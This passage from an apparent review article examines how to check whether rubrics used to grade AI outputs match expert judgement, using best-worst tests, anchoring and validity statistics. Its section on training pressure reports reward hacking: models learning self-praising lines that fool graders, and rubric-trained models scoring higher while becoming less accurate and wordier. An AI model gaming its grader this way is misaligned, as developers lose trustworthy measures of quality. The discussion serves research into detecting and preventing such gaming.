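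Skalnes and colleagues prefer a method that doesn't depend on physicians' answers. They have GPT-5.6 Terra produce answers that pass or fail a whole rubric, either the experts' or a model-written one. This is a sensible way to test whether a model-written rubric rewards the same things as the experts' rubric, but it can't reveal a mistake in the experts' rubric because it takes that rubric as the standard.

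### The studies side by side

In most studies where people judged the outputs, the rubrics came from language models, the public or the researchers. The legal study by Yang and colleagues is still the closest to a test of expert-written rubrics, and the lawyers in it compared outputs in pairs. In the table, "independent" means that the judges did not help write the rubric.

| Study | Judges | Format | Measure | Result | Independent? |
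|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 453 life scientists | Approval of tasks, no comparison of outputs | Share who call the task a strong item | 96.6% | Yes |
| Hitzig and colleagues | 982 members of the public | Ranking of three answers | Pairs in the same order as one person's ranking, and as the crowd's | Just over 60%, and 75% to 76% | 297 yes, 685 no |
| *ResearchQA* | 31 experts, mostly PhD students | Pairwise comparison | Agreement between a model and the experts | 71% without rubrics, 74% with them | Yes, but they saw the rubrics |
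| Guo and colleagues | 29 experts in ten disciplines | Pairwise comparison, as an Elo ranking | Rank correlation for outlines | 0.77 in computer science, 0.90 elsewhere | Yes |
| *From Relevance to Utility* | Annotators, expertise not stated | Pairwise comparison of search results | Agreement between a model and the annotators | 68.7% without rubrics, 79.3% with them | Not stated |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 46 annotators with relevant degrees | Grades from 0 to 4, turned into preferences | Share of 185 disputed cases in which the new method agrees with the annotators | 72%, where chance is about 53% | Yes, but their questions resembled the rubric |
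| *FinProBench* | Four language models | None, human work serves as the reference | Average rubric score | 73.7 for professionals, 69.6 to 70.3 for AI agents | No human judges |
| *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* | Four language models | None, a computer checks the result | Correlation of rubric scores with results | 0.36 | No human judges |
| Skalnes and colleagues | None | None, physicians' answers count as better than spoiled ones | Share of pairs in which the physician's answer scores higher | About 60% | No human judges |

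## What agreement with expert choices cannot show

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but all four AI answers call it safe. One gives clear dosing instructions, and another is a single careless line. Physicians who have to name a best and a worst answer will probably pick those two. If the rubric rewards clear instructions and has no criterion about bleeding, it will also score the clear answer above the careless one. The rubric then passes the test with a best-over-worst rate of 1, even though the answer it scores higher could put the patient in hospital.

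### Adding an absolute standard

Market researchers deal with this problem by anchoring, or tying people's choices to a fixed standard. One option is to add a reference output of known quality to the set, such as an answer that a separate panel of physicians considers barely safe enough to send. The other outputs are all above that standard if reviewers pick the reference as the worst, and all below it if they pick it as the best. The rubric's score for the reference output also gives a rough pass mark for that task. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) describes a precedent in chatbot research, where raters have scored sentences against a reference sentence with a set value.

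A panel needs time to find a reference output, and including one adds a quarter to the reading in a set of four. If reviewers pick it as neither best nor worst, they have shown only that the best output is above the standard and the worst is below it.

The other option is to ask whether each output is acceptable, an anchor question like the one Burton and colleagues suggest for faces. Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, tried two versions of such a question with 1,132 people who were judging the importance of various items. About half said after every set whether all, some or none of its items were very important, which took about four seconds per set. Everybody also ticked the very important items on a list, which took about 19 seconds for 20 items. The list settles every item, but an answer of "some", which people in the main group gave 72% of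 the time, leaves the middle items in a set open. Reviewers who have just read four memos can easily say whether each one is acceptable.

Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, found no significant difference in how well the two versions predicted which video games 448 people would choose. But the predictions were right 64% to 66% of the time when an answer could decide which game a participant won, and only 46% to 50% of the time when the questions were hypothetical. Participants also overstated how much they would buy when the questions were hypothetical. An accountant might likewise approve a memo too readily, so "Would you sign this and send it to the trustees?" is probably a better question than "Is this acceptable?"

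Asking for approval brings back some of the problems of rating scales. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio* documentation warns that anchored scores partly reflect how positive or agreeable each person is. The standard can also shift with the other items on the screen, much as choices can. Lattery's participants were stricter when they saw ten items at once than when they saw four or five. In about 19% of the cases with a clear answer from both versions, they called an item very important after a smaller set but didn't tick it on the list of ten. The reverse happened in only 4% to 5%. A written minimum standard, such as "would not harm a patient who followed it", should reduce both problems.

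### Easy sets and close ones

One very weak memo in every set can make the test too easy. Suppose each set has three memos from leading AI systems and one from a much weaker system. The accountants always pick the weak memo as worst, and the rubric always scores it lowest, but the rubric ranks the other three at random.

| Measure | Three strong memos and a weak one | The three strong memos alone |
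|---|---|---|
| Best-over-worst rate | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pair accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Top match | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The perfect rate comes entirely from the weak memo. People mostly use benchmarks to compare leading systems, and this rubric is useless for that. The top match of 0.33 is a sign of the problem, since it is barely above the 0.25 expected from random scores with four memos.

Something like this happened in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which examines a benchmark for systems that write long, referenced reports on scientific questions. Experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and compared the experts' preferences with the benchmark's automated score, which comes partly from a rubric written by a language model. For reports from the best and worst of six systems, the score agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs.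 For the two best systems, it agreed on only 43.4%, which may be no worse than guessing because a tie counted as a third possible result. The experts also found close pairs harder, and their agreement with each other fell from 73.1% to 55.3%.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with rubrics written by GPT-4.1, which also judged which answer was better. The rubrics scored the better answer higher 66.2% of the time when both answers came from a weak model, but only 40.3% of the time when both came from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, and two good answers can easily tie by meeting all the same criteria.

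The researchers then had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and write criteria based on their differences. In one case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds, the figure for strong answers rose to 49.2%. Pairs of merely good answers helped less. The result is still modest, and experts might disagree with GPT-4.1 about which answers were better.

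A tester can apply the same idea by using narrower sets, in which all four memos come from systems of similar quality, and reporting those results separately. Such sets are harder for the reviewers too. Under the maxdiff model, a perfect rubric has a best-over-worst rate of 0.84 if neighbouring memos are 0.5 apart in latent quality, but only 0.66 if they are 0.2 apart. A rate of 0.65 would therefore be poor in the first case but close to the best possible in the second. The tester has to measure how well the reviewers agree with each other to know which case applies, and will need more tasks to get a clear result.

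### When the experts share a mistake

Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A panel of them would probably have picked an answer recommending antibiotics as the worst in its set, and a rubric written by a colleague would have scored it lowest. The test would have shown perfect agreement, even though bacteria cause many ulcers and antibiotics cure them.

Rubric writers and reviewers often have the same training, so adding more reviewers with that training doesn't help, though reviewers from another country or specialty might. The patient's later outcome would be the best check, but it is rarely available.

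Experts can also share a taste for long or polished work. A length baseline shows how much of the agreement could be due to length, but polish is harder to measure. To check whether polish sways the choices, the tester can include two planted outputs in a set, one polished but seriously wrong and one plain but correct. If the reviewers and the rubric both prefer the polished one, their agreement is not evidence of quality.

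Putting all outputs in the same plain layout removes some of the polish but can introduce its own bias. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* used this approach for its reports. The experts consistently ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the automated score did, and the paper suggests that its own edits were partly to blame. Excluding Elicit raised agreement between the score and the experts from 51.6% to 58.9%.

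### The cost of reading

The experts in that study took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. At that pace, a set of four would take just over an hour. A test with 20 tasks and three reviewers would take about 63 hours, compared with 12 hours for the charity's one-page memos. At the experts' average pay of $31 an hour, the reviewers' time would cost nearly $2,000.

Tired reviewers may start to judge reports by their headings, opening paragraphs and length. However, there seems to be no experiment that gives experts different numbers of long reports and measures how their choices change.

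A tester could get some evidence with little effort by giving half of the reviewers sets of three reports and the other half sets of four, then comparing how often reviewers within each half agree about the same pair. The tester could also plant an obvious error deep inside one report. A reviewer who picks that report as best and doesn't mention the error probably didn't read that far.

For now, sets of three are the safer choice because they cut the reading by a quarter. Limiting the number of sets per day would also help.

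### Overall preferences and separate qualities

When an expert picks the best report, the choice combines everything that expert cares about, so it can't show whether one part of a score measures what it is supposed to. The benchmark in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* averages four measures: how many of the expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, how many of its claims have full support from their citations, and how many of its citations support the claims they accompany. Only the coverage measure comes from the rubric.

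In the main part of the study, experts ranked reports on 200 computer science questions. The rank correlation between the experts' and the benchmark's rankings of the six systems was 0.40, or 0.70 without Elicit. Both figures are rough because they are based on at most six systems. For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers conclude that overall preferences are suitable for comparing whole systems but not for assessing single reports or single measures.

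Experts then gave an overall ranking and judged each quality separately. The table shows how often the rubric's coverage score agreed with the experts.

| Compared with | Questions near the expert's field | Questions the expert wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| The expert's own judgement of coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |

The rubric seems worthless when judged by overall preferences, but it does reasonably well at measuring what it was meant to measure. A low best-over-worst rate may therefore mean that the experts cared about something the rubric was never meant to cover, such as how good the citations were. Asking reviewers about each quality can reveal this, but it roughly doubled the time they spent on three reports, to 90 minutes.

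Experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citations. The AI safety researchers in TASTE similarly disagreed about how much novelty and feasibility should count.

Agreement also seems to depend on how well the experts know the topic. The benchmark's overall score agreed with experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs when the questions were near their field, but on 57.3% of 75 pairs when they had written the questions about topics they knew in depth. This difference could be due to chance, given so few pairs, or to the questions, which differed between the two groups.

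A follow-up gives stronger evidence. The researchers showed experts 151 disagreements with the language model about whether part of a report was relevant. The experts held to their own view in 15% to 17% of cases, however well they knew the topic. They deferred to the model more often when the question was only near their field, and called the difference a matter of opinion more often when they had written the question themselves.

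The right reviewers therefore depend on who will use the outputs. If a benchmark is for charity specialists, general accountants may choose different memos than those specialists would. The researchers suggest recruiting specialists to judge detailed content and people with broader knowledge to represent general users.

### Rubrics under training pressure

A best-worst test normally uses outputs that nobody has tuned to the rubric. But when a company trains a model on rubric scores, the training tunes the model's outputs to the rubric. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. After many rounds, the model may have learned to score higher without giving better answers.

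Rubric writers can't foresee every way a model might exploit a grader. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how models learned to praise themselves with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the grader. Few people would think to write a criterion against such self-praise in advance, and the outputs in an ordinary best-worst test would rarely contain it.

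Their solution is to keep adding criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares pairs of answers, one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences the rubric misses and writes criteria for them. No human experts make these comparisons.

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare a system's answers with those of a reference system. Training with fixed, human-written rubrics produced a win rate of 46.4% on this test, and adding new criteria raised it to 55.0%. After an adjustment for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the unadjusted gain.

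Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that a rubric can badly mislead even with a good grader. They trained a small model on medical questions, then had three leading language models compare its answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

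Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics covered too little of what an answer should avoid. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, compared with 76.1% in HealthBench. In the charity's rubric, such criteria account for 20 of the 26 points that can be gained or lost. A model can earn these points by adding material, and few penalties apply to the errors and padding that come with it.

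The judges in this study were language models, and experts might have rated the longer answers higher. Language models also wrote the rubrics used in training. But the researchers found the same pattern on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, so having experts write the rubrics may not be enough to solve the problem.

More of the credit is undeserved when the grader is weak. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

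Others have proposed simpler defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training.

Training also pushes answers towards the top of the scale, where Zhang and colleagues found rubrics least accurate. According to their mathematical analysis, errors in scoring the best answers do by far the most damage in training. A rubric that has passed a test on ordinary outputs therefore needs to be tested again once training has changed the outputs. Each new set of answers should include one from before training. If experts prefer that older answer but the rubric scores the newer ones higher, developers should stop training and fix the rubric.

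### Other evidence that a rubric is valid

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks for what psychologists call "construct validity", which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review distinguishes several kinds of validity, and each suggests a different check for a rubric.

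| Kind of validity | Question about a rubric | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does it look sensible? | Ask reviewers whether they approve of it |
| Content | Does it cover everything important? | Have experts compare it with the demands of the task |
| Convergent | Do its scores agree with another measure of quality? | Run a best-worst test |
| Discriminant | Are its scores independent of things other than quality? | Compare the scores with length |
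| Predictive | Do high scores go with good results later? | Follow up on decisions based on the outputs |

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. For content, there is a simple statistic from the 1970s. Each of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential, and if $n$ of them say yes, its content validity ratio is

$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

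If four of five accountants call a criterion essential, its ratio is 0.6. The ratio is 1 if they all do and −1 if none do.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* uses this ratio to check the weights in expert-written rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the less essential criteria carried more points on average than the more essential ones. An output that failed an essential criterion but met all the others could still keep, on average, up to 95% of the score. However, GPT-5.5 played all the experts on the panel, so real specialists should confirm these results before anyone changes the weights.

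The same study checks the panel with near-miss criteria, which sound relevant but belong to a neighbouring subject. For the charity's memo, one might be "Explains the effect on shareholders' dividends", which doesn't apply because a charity has no shareholders. Vague criteria such as "Is well written" serve a similar purpose. If a panel rates these as highly as the rubric's own criteria, its approval means very little. Benchmark makers who report that over 90% of reviewers approved could easily add a few such criteria to the list.

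Content review might also catch some problems before training. When the researchers rewrote half of a rubric's criteria to make them easy to game, the average content validity ratio fell further than for any other fault they introduced. A best-worst test on ordinary outputs could easily miss this weakness, because those outputs would not have been written to exploit it.

Experts can approve of a rubric whose scores often differ from their own judgements, as in the study of business questions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts compared three rubrics for each of 25 questions. The benchmark's model-written rubrics won 70% of their match-ups, while rubrics written by people won 28%. Yet in the main part of that study, coverage scores from the benchmark's rubrics agreed with the experts' overall preferences on only 47.3% of pairs.
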